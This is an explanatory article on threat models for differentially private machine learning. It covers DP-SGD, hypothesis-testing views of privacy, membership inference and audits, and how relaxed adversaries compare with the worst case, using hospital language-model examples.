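# Threat models for differentially private machine learning: worst-case and relaxed adversaries

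## What is differential privacy, and how does it protect training data?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for publishing statistics from sensitive databases. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) lists Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau among its adopters. In machine learning, the computation is training and the result is the trained model.

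Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its patients' notes and shares the model with other clinics. Encryption and access control keep the notes inside the hospital, but they don't prevent an outsider who has only the model from working back from its behaviour to the notes. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) calls this indirect leakage.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small US family practices, then prompted it with what various outsiders might know. Given only a patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children, the model recovered sensitive diagnoses about as well as chance. Given the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, provider, practice),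 95.9% of the notes it generated contained text copied word for word from that patient's record. Mentions of abortion or HIV in the generated notes separated patients with that history from patients without it, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.82 respectively. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The scores were 0.29 and 0.32 lower for similar patients whose notes were not in the training set, so the model was doing more than inferring diagnoses from age and sex. The notes contained real names and every training patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than to a typical case.

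Other models leak far less. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the coded medical histories of 228,508 hospital patients, with a random label, A or B, attached to each history. The model could barely recall the labels, with an AUROC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others. A second model, deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients, recalled them almost perfectly. A hospital can run such tests on its own model, but even if an attack fails, a better one might succeed.

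Not everything a model reveals about a patient counts as a leak. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with tuberculosis. A model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not do so for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data.

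The fact that a person's record was in the training data can be sensitive. If a hospital builds a dosage model only from patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was used also learns the diagnosis. Deciding whether a given record was in the training data is called *membership inference*. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, carried out the first such attack on machine learning models. They trained imitation models on data they knew, then used those models' predictions on training records and unseen ones to train a classifier to tell the two apart. On Texas hospital discharge records, the attack was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

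### The definition

Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in one record, but authors define that difference in different ways. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, add or remove a record, while Dong and colleagues replace one. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, note that a guarantee under one definition often implies a guarantee under the other, but only up to a constant factor. Readers may therefore need to know which definition each published number uses before comparing them.

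Let M be any randomised computation on a dataset, which the literature calls a *mechanism*. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing a single record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose that, without a patient's record in the training data, there is a 10% chance that an insurer consults the hospital's model and refuses the patient cover. At ε = 0.1, including the record can raise that chance to at most about 11%. The factor e^ε is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8, where the inequality alone guarantees very little.

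The allowance δ has to be tiny because a mechanism that picks one of a dataset's N records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. Abadi and colleagues therefore want δ to be less than 1/N. Even then, *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero does not alone rule out a catastrophic failure, so one has to look at the mechanism. Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) is the standard textbook treatment.

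### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy problem to explain how much randomness a computation needs. The task is to publish the sum of a list of numbers, one per person, each between −1 and 1.

The *sensitivity* Δ of a quantity is the most that one record can change it. Adding or removing a person moves this sum by at most 1, so Δ = 1. Replacing a person can turn a −1 into a 1, so under that convention Δ = 2. The *Gaussian mechanism* computes the sum and adds a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For ε below 1, it is enough to set

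σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives σ ≈ 9.7. The noise does not grow with the number of people, so an error of about ten hardly matters in a sum over 10,000 patients but makes a sum over 20 unreliable.

The bound on each value is essential. Nasr and colleagues consider a list of zeros with one unbounded entry, which is either 2σ or −2σ. For any σ, the sign of the noisy sum almost always reveals which.

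Detection depends on the ratio of sensitivity to noise, μ = Δ/σ, called the *effect size*, which is about 0.1 here. Many published guarantees for Gaussian noise use μ in place of ε and δ.

Two properties make such guarantees usable in larger systems. The first is *post-processing*: further computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. Rounding the noisy sum to the nearest ten, for instance, keeps the same guarantee. The second is *composition*: several private releases from the same data are still private when taken together, but with a larger budget. Two noisy sums, each with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, together have at worst ε = 1 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. For Gaussian noise, Dong and colleagues give an exact rule in which the combined effect size is the square root of the sum of the squared effect sizes, so two releases at μ = 0.1 have a combined μ of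 about 0.14. Guarantees that assume a weaker adversary do not always compose in this way.

The guarantee is weaker for people who appear in more than one record. If a mechanism has effect size μ for one record, it has effect size at most kμ for a group of k records. Patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' training set had 14 notes each on average, so a guarantee of μ per note would give a patient with 14 notes a guarantee of only 14μ. A hospital that wants to protect patients should treat all of a patient's data as one record.

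### Training a model: DP-SGD

Abadi and colleagues' method, *DP-SGD* (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), adds noise during training rather than to the finished parameters. They explain that nobody has a useful tight bound on how far one record can move the final parameters of a neural network, and noise that covered the worst case would make the model useless. Modi and colleagues still describe DP-SGD as the standard way to train models privately.

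Ordinary training repeats a small step many thousands of times. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes a *gradient* for each one (the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the error on that example), and moves the parameters the opposite way. One step of DP-SGD goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch at random. Each record enters it independently with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately, and clip it: if its length exceeds a fixed bound C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
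3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = zC to every coordinate of the sum. The number z is the *noise multiplier*.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, and move the parameters a short way against the result.

This is the same as the toy sum, with gradients in place of numbers. Clipping does the job of the interval from −1 to 1 by ensuring that one record can move the sum by at most C. The sensitivity is therefore C, and the effect size of a step is C/(zC) = 1/z for a record in the batch. The parameter update is post-processing of the noisy sum. A record outside the batch has no effect on the step, so random sampling strengthens the guarantee, provided the choice of batch stays secret. The proof relies on the independent draws in step 1, but Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that in practice trainers shuffle the data and cut it into batches because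 that is faster.

Composition then combines the steps into one guarantee for the whole run, and the resulting ε depends heavily on the accounting method. According to Nasr and colleagues, simply adding up the budget of every step gives ε far above 10,000 for accurate neural networks. Abadi and colleagues devised a *privacy accountant* that tracks the accumulated loss much more closely. For q = 0.01, z = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, where the best general composition theorem of the time gave 9.34. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) treats the numerical accountants now in use as exact up to rounding error.

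### Privacy as a hypothesis test

Recasting the definition as a statistical test helps show a patient how likely an attacker is to succeed. Dong and colleagues call the person in question Alice. The adversary sees the output and must decide between two hypotheses: the training data did not contain Alice's record, or it did. The *false positive rate* α is how often the adversary reports membership when Alice is absent. The *power* 1−β is how often the adversary reports it when she is present, where β is the miss rate.

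The definition limits both at once. Let S be the set of outputs on which the adversary answers "member". Then α is the probability of S without Alice and the power is the probability of S with her, so the inequality above becomes

1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ.

For the noisy sum with ε = 0.5, an adversary who accepts a 5% false positive rate can detect Alice at most 8.2% of the time.

The bound is true but loose. The *trade-off function* records the smallest miss rate that any test can reach at each false positive rate, and so describes the adversary's prospects completely. For Gaussian noise with effect size μ it is

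β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Applied to the noisy sum, it puts the highest possible power at 6.2% for the same 5% of false alarms. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an adversary can hold both error rates to 7%, which is hardly privacy at all.

A single (ε, δ) pair can give a much looser bound on an attacker's success than the full trade-off function. Gomez and colleagues examined a published DP-SGD run for image classification. At a false positive rate of 10%, the trade-off function caps the true positive rate at 61%, while the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone caps it at 99.95%.

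ε is an upper bound on what an adversary can learn, and a better analysis can lower it without changing the model. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) trained a simple classifier on shopping records and analysed the same noise level in three ways, getting ε values of 125, 12.3 and 1. All three values describe the same classifier, on which a membership attack found 5.6% of the members at a 5% false positive rate. Some of the sharper analyses are confusingly called "relaxed definitions" of differential privacy. They relax the mathematics of the bound but still assume an equally strong adversary.

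That adversary is very strong. The definition holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, and its probabilities come only from the mechanism's own randomness, so the adversary's uncertainty about the other patients adds nothing to the protection. Abadi and colleagues state that their guarantee allows for an adversary who controls some or all of the remaining training data. The standard proof for DP-SGD also treats the noisy result of every step as public, although most developers release only the final model.

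Protecting against the adversary in the definition greatly reduces accuracy. In results that Modi and colleagues cite for CIFAR-10, a common image-recognition benchmark, the best accuracy at ε ≈ 1 was 60%, and passing 80% took ε ≈ 8. Training without differential privacy exceeds 99%. A billing clerk with an appointment reminder knows a few facts about one patient and has never seen the other records. The clerk could therefore learn less than the adversary in the definition, so less noise might be enough to protect the patient.

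## What does a threat model for private training have to specify?

How much less the clerk could learn depends on what the clerk lacks, which ε doesn't specify. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, point out that the definition of differential privacy does not explicitly mention an adversary. The definition limits only how much the output probabilities can differ when one record changes. To work out what that limit means for a patient's risk, we have to imagine someone who sees the output, combines it with what they already know, and learns something they shouldn't. A *threat model* describes what that person knows, sees, can change and wants.

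A privacy bound against the strongest adversary also holds against every weaker one, so a designer can safely leave the adversary's limits unspecified. But the bound may be useless as an estimate of the risk from a weaker adversary. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an adversary who starts from even odds can guess membership correctly at most 73% of the time (Swanberg, Annamalai et al., 2025, *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*). At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, so the bound guarantees almost no protection. Yet the best reconstruction attacks have failed against models trained with DP-SGD at ε between 10² and 10⁹.

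### Knowledge, capabilities, goals and targets

Security researchers usually describe an attacker by its knowledge, capabilities and goal, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) do in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Ghazi and colleagues group the assumptions that weaken the adversary in differential privacy under the same three headings, plus a fourth for the target, and find a weakness in each group.

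The assumption that the adversary does not know every other record may become false after the model is released, because somebody may publish the missing records when it is too late to withdraw the model.

A threat model can also assume that the adversary attacks typical *targets* in typical datasets. The noise then has to hide only a typical person's influence, so a patient with a rare disease, whose record may change the model far more than most, gets the least protection. Ghazi and colleagues add that giving such people less protection is often unnecessary, since clipping already limits the influence of unusual records.

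Assumptions about *capabilities* limit the adversary's computing power or the kinds of attack they will try. If a hospital attacks its own model and fails, the result is useful only if the real attacker resembles the simulated one. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that access to models and training data is often more restricted than researchers assume in their attacks.

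Finally, the adversary may have a narrow *goal*. Differential privacy protects any one-bit fact about a person, while a real attacker may want only one attribute. The redistricting data from the 2020 US Census has ε = 13.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶ as a whole, but Ghazi and colleagues calculate that ε is 7.85 for an adversary who wants only a person's race and ethnicity. Accounting by attribute does not work when a sensitive fact is spread over many attributes, as a home address is in a series of location records.

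### The Cummings taxonomy

*Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks in more detail, using nine dimensions grouped under three roles: a crafter who sets up the scenario, an attacker, and an evaluator who decides whether the attack worked. Where the options can be meaningfully ordered, they are listed from the strongest adversary to the weakest. Most of the examples below come from the hospital model.

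The crafter has three choices to make.

- *How the dataset arises.* The crafter may construct it, for example by giving every record except the target a gradient of zero. Otherwise it comes from a distribution, as when a hospital trains on whichever patients happened to visit. In that case the guarantee holds only on average, or with high probability, over possible datasets.
- *The privacy unit.* This is a group (a family with a hereditary disease), an individual (all of one patient's notes) or a single item (one note).
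- *Where the target comes from.* The crafter may choose it, say a mislabelled image that the model can fit only by memorising it, or pick a training record at random.

The attacker has four dimensions.

- *Access to the mechanism.* The strongest attacker can alter gradients while training runs. Below that come an attacker who reads the gradients of every batch, one who receives the final parameters, one who can only send prompts to a hosted model, and one who sees nothing.
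- *Knowledge of the population.* An attacker may know how common each diagnosis is among the hospital's patients, hold random samples from the same population, know only an approximation such as national health statistics, or know just which fields a record contains.
- *Knowledge of the dataset.* A clinic that contributed notes to the training set knows a chosen part of it, someone with a leaked random batch knows a random part, and an outsider knows none. In membership inference the attacker typically has every record but one.
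- *Goal.* The attacker may want to know whether a patient's notes were in the training data (membership inference), whether a known patient has HIV (attribute inference), a description that fits exactly one patient (singling out), or the text of a note (reconstruction).

The evaluator needs a baseline and a metric. If 95% of a hospital's patients do not have HIV, an attacker who always guesses that a patient does not have it is right 95% of the time without using the model. Cummings and colleagues therefore compare the attacker with a baseline attacker who usually differs only in lacking access to the mechanism. If the attacker starts out knowing little about the population, anything they learn from the model about patients in general will look like a successful attack, even though it is not a leak. The metric depends on the goal: power at a low false positive rate for membership inference,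 the chance of an exact match for attribute inference, or mean squared error for reconstruction. Swanberg and colleagues add another dimension, the number of people the adversary attacks at once.

Multiplying the options for the crafter and the attacker gives 2,880 combinations, though not all make sense. Theoretical work has concentrated on a small subset in which the adversary knows the entire rest of the dataset. When Cummings and colleagues applied the taxonomy to a release of Israeli birth records, they found that nobody had studied one of the most ordinary attackers, a curious individual who has no records and tries to reconstruct anyone's.

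### Why "white-box" and "black-box" are not enough

Researchers often reduce a threat model to two words, and Modi and colleagues observe that papers on privacy audits use them inconsistently. In an *audit*, an auditor attacks a training algorithm to find a lower bound on its privacy loss, usually by planting a *canary* (a record or gradient) and trying to detect it.

The term "black-box" is confusing partly because different fields release different things. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), the black-box adversary receives all the final model's parameters and can set the initial parameters. In *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024), which covers programs that generate synthetic data, an adversary with the trained generator's parameters is white-box, and the black-box adversary has only the synthetic records. Elsewhere, "black-box"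 means that the adversary sends queries to a model. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues avoid the term for this reason in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025).

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" also conflate what an adversary sees with what it can change. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) uses two white-box adversaries. Both see every intermediate update, but one inserts gradients directly and the other can insert only a training example. Its black-box adversary inserts a training example and sees only the finished model. If an audit finds less leakage in the black-box setting than against the adversary who inserts gradients, the drop could come from the adversary's limited view or from its inability to insert gradients.

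Modi and colleagues use two separate axes instead. The first is what the auditor sees: *full state* means the model's parameters throughout training, and *hidden state* means only the final ones. The second is what the auditor can alter: raw inputs (*input space*) or the gradient that a record produces (*gradient space*). All four combinations are possible:

- Full state with gradient space is what the standard proof for DP-SGD allows.
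- Full state with input space suits federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and participants can see its updates.
- Hidden state with gradient space appears in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), where the adversary fixes a whole sequence of gradients before training begins.
- Hidden state with input space is, according to the recent work that Modi and colleagues cite, closest to how people train private models in practice.

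A trainer can often enforce the last of these by computing all gradients in-house and publishing no checkpoints. The axes don't distinguish an outsider who downloads the weights from one who can only send prompts, a difference that matters to a hospital.

### The neighbouring relation is part of the threat model

The choice of neighbouring datasets determines which two possibilities the adversary has to tell apart. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) divides this choice into the privacy unit and *adjacency*, which is how the two datasets may differ. Besides *add/remove* and *replace-one* adjacency (the latter also called substitute or edit), researchers use *zero-out* adjacency, which replaces the target's record with a blank one that contributes nothing.

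Under add/remove adjacency, the adversary tries to determine whether Alice was in the training data, while under replace-one adjacency, the adversary already knows she was and tries to determine whether her diagnosis was A or B.

Add/remove adjacency suits a user who wants to opt out of training, and it simplifies the analysis of randomly drawn batches, according to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025). Zero-out adjacency has a similar meaning and keeps the two datasets the same size. Most software libraries for private training compute ε under add/remove, as Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Membership*. A developer who wants to protect diagnoses or labels may therefore quote an ε that measures the protection of membership instead.

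In DP-SGD, replacing a record can move the sum of clipped gradients by 2C, twice as far as removing one, so the effect size μ doubles. For Gaussian noise, this formula converts μ into ε and δ:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At δ = 10⁻⁵, a single noisy sum has ε ≈ 4.4 when μ = 1 and ε ≈ 10.0, more than double, when μ = 2. The common rule of thumb that replace-one guarantees are "twice as strong" leaves out a change in δ. The general theorem behind it doubles ε but also multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. At ε = 8, that factor is almost 3,000, which turns a δ of 10⁻⁵ into 0.03. If δ has to stay fixed, ε must increase further to compensate.

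Pradhan and colleagues tested whether an attacker can exploit the gap. They trained many copies of a model, half with a target record and half with a replacement, and guessed which record each copy was trained on. The error rates of those guesses give a lower bound on ε.

The first experiment used the worst case, in which every other record had a gradient of zero and the target and its replacement had opposite gradients of length C. Across 25,000 runs, the measured ε exceeded the value that add/remove accounting gives for the same noise and closely followed the value from replace-one accounting.

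The other experiments used ordinary data:

- They took an image model pretrained on public data and retrained its last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 2,500 training runs per audit. Planted gradients again pushed the measured ε above the add/remove value. So did planted images when batches contained a large share of the data, but this effect faded with smaller batches and later in training.
- A sentiment classifier trained on 5,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, gave similar results. Planted gradients came close to the replace-one bound, and planted inputs could exceed the add/remove one.
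- For a small network trained from scratch on 50,000 shopping records (Purchase100), planted records never exceeded the add/remove value, though planted gradients did.

These audits are consistent with the add/remove guarantee, whose ε doesn't apply to replacement. They show that an attacker can exploit the gap between the two in fine-tuning, which is how a hospital with limited data would probably train. The negative result on shopping records is weaker evidence, because audits with few runs underestimate leakage. With small batches, the estimates were still rising at 2,500 runs.

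### Four adversaries compared

The table compares the worst-case adversary with three relaxed ones, each lacking one piece of information that the worst-case adversary has. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), the worst-case adversary knows the batch size and the sum of all the other clipped gradients, so it can subtract everything except the noise and the target's possible contribution. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) takes away the adversary's knowledge of the target record, which lowers ε from 0.95 to 0.37 at μ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁴. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the term "average-dataset" threat model when the adversary doesn't know the other records. The last column is the hidden-state setting.

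| Dimension | Worst-case adversary | Without the target record | Without the other records | Final model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Any dataset, even a constructed one | Any dataset | Random draws from a distribution | Any dataset |
| Privacy unit and adjacency | As the guarantee states | Same | Same | Same |
| Target | Chosen, content known | Content unknown | Chosen, content known | Chosen, content known |
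| Access to training | Noisy result of every step | Noisy result of every step | Everything the mechanism releases | Final parameters |
| Knowledge of the population | Unlimited | Unlimited, but not enough to identify the target's content | The distribution | Unlimited |
| Knowledge of the other records | All | All | None | All |
| Goal | Tell neighbouring datasets apart | Same | Same | Same |
| Baseline | Guessing without the output | Same | Same | Same |
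| Metric | Power at each false positive rate | Same | Same | Same |

The first and third columns lie on a continuum. In *Statistical Privacy* (2025), the adversary may know some of the other entries exactly and only the distribution of the rest. Differential privacy is the extreme case in which the adversary knows every entry but one.

A bound for one column covers a real attacker only if that attacker is no stronger than the column's adversary in any row. The billing clerk can send prompts to the model, has no other patient's notes, and knows one patient's name, date of birth and visit date. The second column does not cover the clerk, because the clerk knows part of the target record. The third does, provided that the clerk has no other patient's notes and the guarantee uses replace-one adjacency. Replace-one adjacency is needed because the clerk already knows that the patient visited and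 wants to learn what the note contains.

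## What does the worst-case adversary know, and how well can it do?

The worst-case adversary knows everything about the hospital's data and training procedure except whether the target record was used and which random numbers the mechanism drew.

In *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens*, Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues describe the contest as a game between the adversary and a *curator*, who holds the data and runs the mechanism.

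1. The adversary picks a function f with known sensitivity Δ and builds two neighbouring datasets: D, without the target record, and D′, with it.
2. The curator secretly computes f on one of them, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and publishes the result y.
3. The adversary uses everything it knows to say which dataset the curator used.

The adversary can make D as small as a single record. Any further complication would only make its task harder.

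The adversary who knows every record but one doesn't have to exist. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) describes it as hypothetical, because the definition of differential privacy makes no assumptions about what anyone knows. Newcomers often find this adversary excessive, according to a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, because anyone who knows that much probably has access to the raw data already.

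### The best possible test

Suppose the hospital publishes a noisy count of its patients with HIV. One patient changes the count by at most 1, and the noise has standard deviation 1, so μ = 1. The adversary knows that 412 of the other patients have HIV and that the target has it too, so the true count is 413 if the target is in the data and 412 if not. The published figure is 413.9. Subtracting 412 leaves 1.9, which is either all noise or 1 from the target plus 0.9 of noise.

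The same subtraction works for any function. The adversary computes x = y − f(D), which removes the other records from the problem. If the target is absent, x comes from N(0, σ²), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². If the target is present and moves f by the full Δ, x comes from N(Δ, σ²). The adversary then has to decide which of these two known distributions produced x.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable x is with the target than without it:

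Λ(x) = exp((2Δx − Δ²) / 2σ²).

For x = 1.9 the ratio Λ is e^1.4, or about 4, so the published figure is about four times as likely if the target is in the data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that reports membership when Λ exceeds a threshold detects the target at least as often as any other test with the same false positive rate. Because Λ rises with x, the best test reports membership when x exceeds some number t.

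The false positive rate fixes t. Without the target, x exceeds t with probability 1 − Φ(t/σ), so a false positive rate of α requires t = σΦ⁻¹(1 − α). With the target, x falls below t, and the adversary misses, with probability Φ((t − Δ)/σ). Substituting t gives

β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

This is the trade-off function given earlier for Gaussian noise. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) calls it the tightest possible characterisation of the mechanism's guarantee. The adversary can achieve this trade-off, so no analysis under the same assumptions could give a tighter guarantee.

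| Effect size μ | Power at α = 5% | Power at α = 0.1% | Correct guesses at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.14% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 1 | 26% | 1.8% | 69% |
| 2 | 64% | 14% | 84% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% | 93% |

A power of 1.8% is 18 times the false positive rate of 0.1%. If the adversary played the game at μ = 1 against 1,000 patients who were in the data and 1,000 who weren't, it would correctly name about 18 and wrongly name about one. It would miss nearly all the patients in the data, but those it named would have good reason to worry.

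A trained model is a list of millions of numbers, but the same formula applies because the adversary knows the target's contribution as a vector and can measure the output along that vector's direction alone. In every perpendicular direction, the noise is the same whether or not the target is present.

Gaussian noise needs a δ because Λ has no upper limit, so no finite ε covers every output. At μ = 1, the ratio exceeds e^4.4, about 80, only when x is above 4.9, which happens about once in 20,000 releases even with the target present. The pair ε ≈ 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ allows for those rare outputs.

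### How sure can the adversary become?

The patient may care less about error rates than about what the adversary ends up believing. Suppose the adversary starts with a probability p that the target is in the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by the likelihood ratio, and when δ = 0, differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε. The adversary's final probability is therefore at most

p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

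From even odds (p = 1/2) this becomes e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which gives the 73% mentioned earlier for ε = 1 and more than 99.9% for ε = 7. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proves the converse. If the belief of an adversary who knows all the other records can never move outside these limits in either direction, whatever the dataset, target and p, then the mechanism is differentially private with that ε.

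Kazan and colleagues show that the adversary's probability can rise most when it starts below even odds, at p = 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = 1 it can rise from 38% to 62%, and at ε = 7 from 3% to 97%. So at ε = 7, an insurer who thinks it unlikely that a particular patient was in an HIV study could become almost certain of it.

When δ is above zero, the limits can fail, and they don't necessarily hold with probability 1 − δ. In an example from Kazan and colleagues, a manager receives a noisy summary of staff answers to whether they feel supported, released with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The manager starts out 50% sure that one employee answered "no". If δ were 0, the manager's final probability would always lie between 48% and 52%. With δ = 10⁻⁷, it provably does so at least 99% of the time.

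The bound e^ε/(1 + e^ε) is loose for Gaussian noise, as are other bounds that rest on a single ε. At μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it limits accuracy to 98.8%, while the best possible test is right 69% of the time.

All these limits on belief assume an adversary who already knows almost everything. An adversary who knows less can change their beliefs by more. For example, if a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer who didn't know this will think a smoker is at higher risk, whether or not that smoker took part. According to *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, the limit on what an adversary can infer about one record doesn't automatically carry over to adversaries who know less. Kazan and colleagues note that it does carry over if people's records are independent, which is doubtful for a contagious disease.

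Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) formulate a guarantee that, whatever the adversary already knows, its conclusions will be nearly the same whether or not the target's record was used. A less informed adversary therefore can't do better at the membership game than the worst-case adversary. It may learn a great deal about the smoker, but not from the smoker's own record.

### What the adversary sees during DP-SGD

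The game has one release, but DP-SGD makes thousands. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, by Ertan and van Dijk, describes two adversaries who could observe them. The practical adversary eavesdrops on federated training and sees the noisy, averaged update from each step. The worst-case adversary, described earlier, also knows the batch sizes and the sum of the other clipped gradients. The paper uses zero-out adjacency, which replaces the target's record with a blank one.

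After subtracting the other gradients, the adversary is left with the noise, plus the target's clipped gradient if the target was in that batch. Each step is therefore a round of the game above, with effect size 1/z, where z is the noise multiplier.

The adversary still doesn't know which batch the target was in. Suppose training passes through the data once, in M batches. If the target is absent, the adversary has M draws from a standard normal distribution. If the target is present and its gradient has the full length C, one of those draws has mean 1/z instead of 0. The adversary can simply look at the largest draw. The largest of M pure-noise draws averages at most √(2 ln M), or about 3.5 for 390 batches, so the target's step tends to stand out if 1/z is bigger than that. Ertan and van Dijk prove that either z is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the adversary can do much better than guessing. In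 the second case, with 390 batches, it can keep the sum of its false positive and miss rates to at most about 0.56, compared with 1 for guessing.

The threshold falls very slowly as the dataset grows. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for ImageNet's 1.3 million images and 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion captioned images.

Training with z at the threshold doesn't give meaningful privacy either. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is 0.29, and ε is at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and at least 219 after 25. This much noise already cut test accuracy after 25 passes from 82.2% to 43.4%. A text classifier's accuracy fell less, from 91.4% to 82.6%.

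These experiments overstate the accuracy lost to privacy. Ertan and van Dijk kept most of the settings that worked best without noise and weren't trying for the highest accuracy, so their results fell well short of the 80% that others have reached at ε ≈ 8. The theorem doesn't depend on those choices, but it covers only a single pass over the data and a target whose gradient reaches the clipping bound. Drawing each batch independently, as the standard proof requires, doesn't change the threshold, but it somewhat weakens the bound on the adversary's errors because the target then has about a 37% chance of never entering a batch.

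Ertan and van Dijk attribute this conflict to the adversary in the definition rather than to DP-SGD itself, and ask whether that adversary is too strong. The proven bound is nearly tight for such an adversary, since Kaissis and colleagues cite audits in which attackers with worst-case access come close to it.

### When the mechanism differs from the one in the proof

An adversary who sees every step can also exploit details that the proof leaves out. In practice, a trainer divides the noisy sum of gradients by a batch size before updating the model. Proofs usually analyse the noisy sum and treat the division as post-processing, which is valid only if the divisor is the same with and without the target. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the divisor often differs. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset has N records and its neighbour has N + 1,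 so the expected batch sizes are qN and q(N + 1). After division, the noise has a slightly smaller spread for the larger dataset.

An adversary can learn almost nothing about the spread from one coordinate of the update, but the spread differs by the same factor in all n coordinates of a model with n parameters. For an adversary who can subtract the other gradients, a rough calculation puts the effect size of this difference at √(2n)/N per step, where N is the number of training records. For a model with 1.5 million parameters, that is about 0.03 with 60,000 records and 1.7 with 1,000. The usual guarantee doesn't account for this effect because it doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

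In some settings, at a miss rate of 0.5, Wang and colleagues find a false positive rate below 0.2, whereas the standard analysis guaranteed more than 0.4. If every record is in every batch (q = 1), their analysis is exact, so the extra leakage is real. With random batches, they show only that the guarantee they can prove is weaker, and an attacker may not be able to exploit the whole difference.

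They also audited the code of four published methods, and all four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. The audits compared datasets of four and five records over a single training step, because larger ones would have taken too much computation. These audits are good evidence of a flaw, but they don't measure how much a hospital's model would leak.

If both neighbouring datasets use the same divisor, the standard guarantee applies again. Recent versions of Opacus, Meta's widely used library for DP-SGD, round the expected batch size down to a whole number, so neighbouring datasets usually share a divisor. But at q = 0.005, a dataset of 59,999 records gives a divisor of 299 and one of 60,000 gives 300, a much larger mismatch than before rounding. A trainer can avoid the problem by dividing by a constant chosen in advance.

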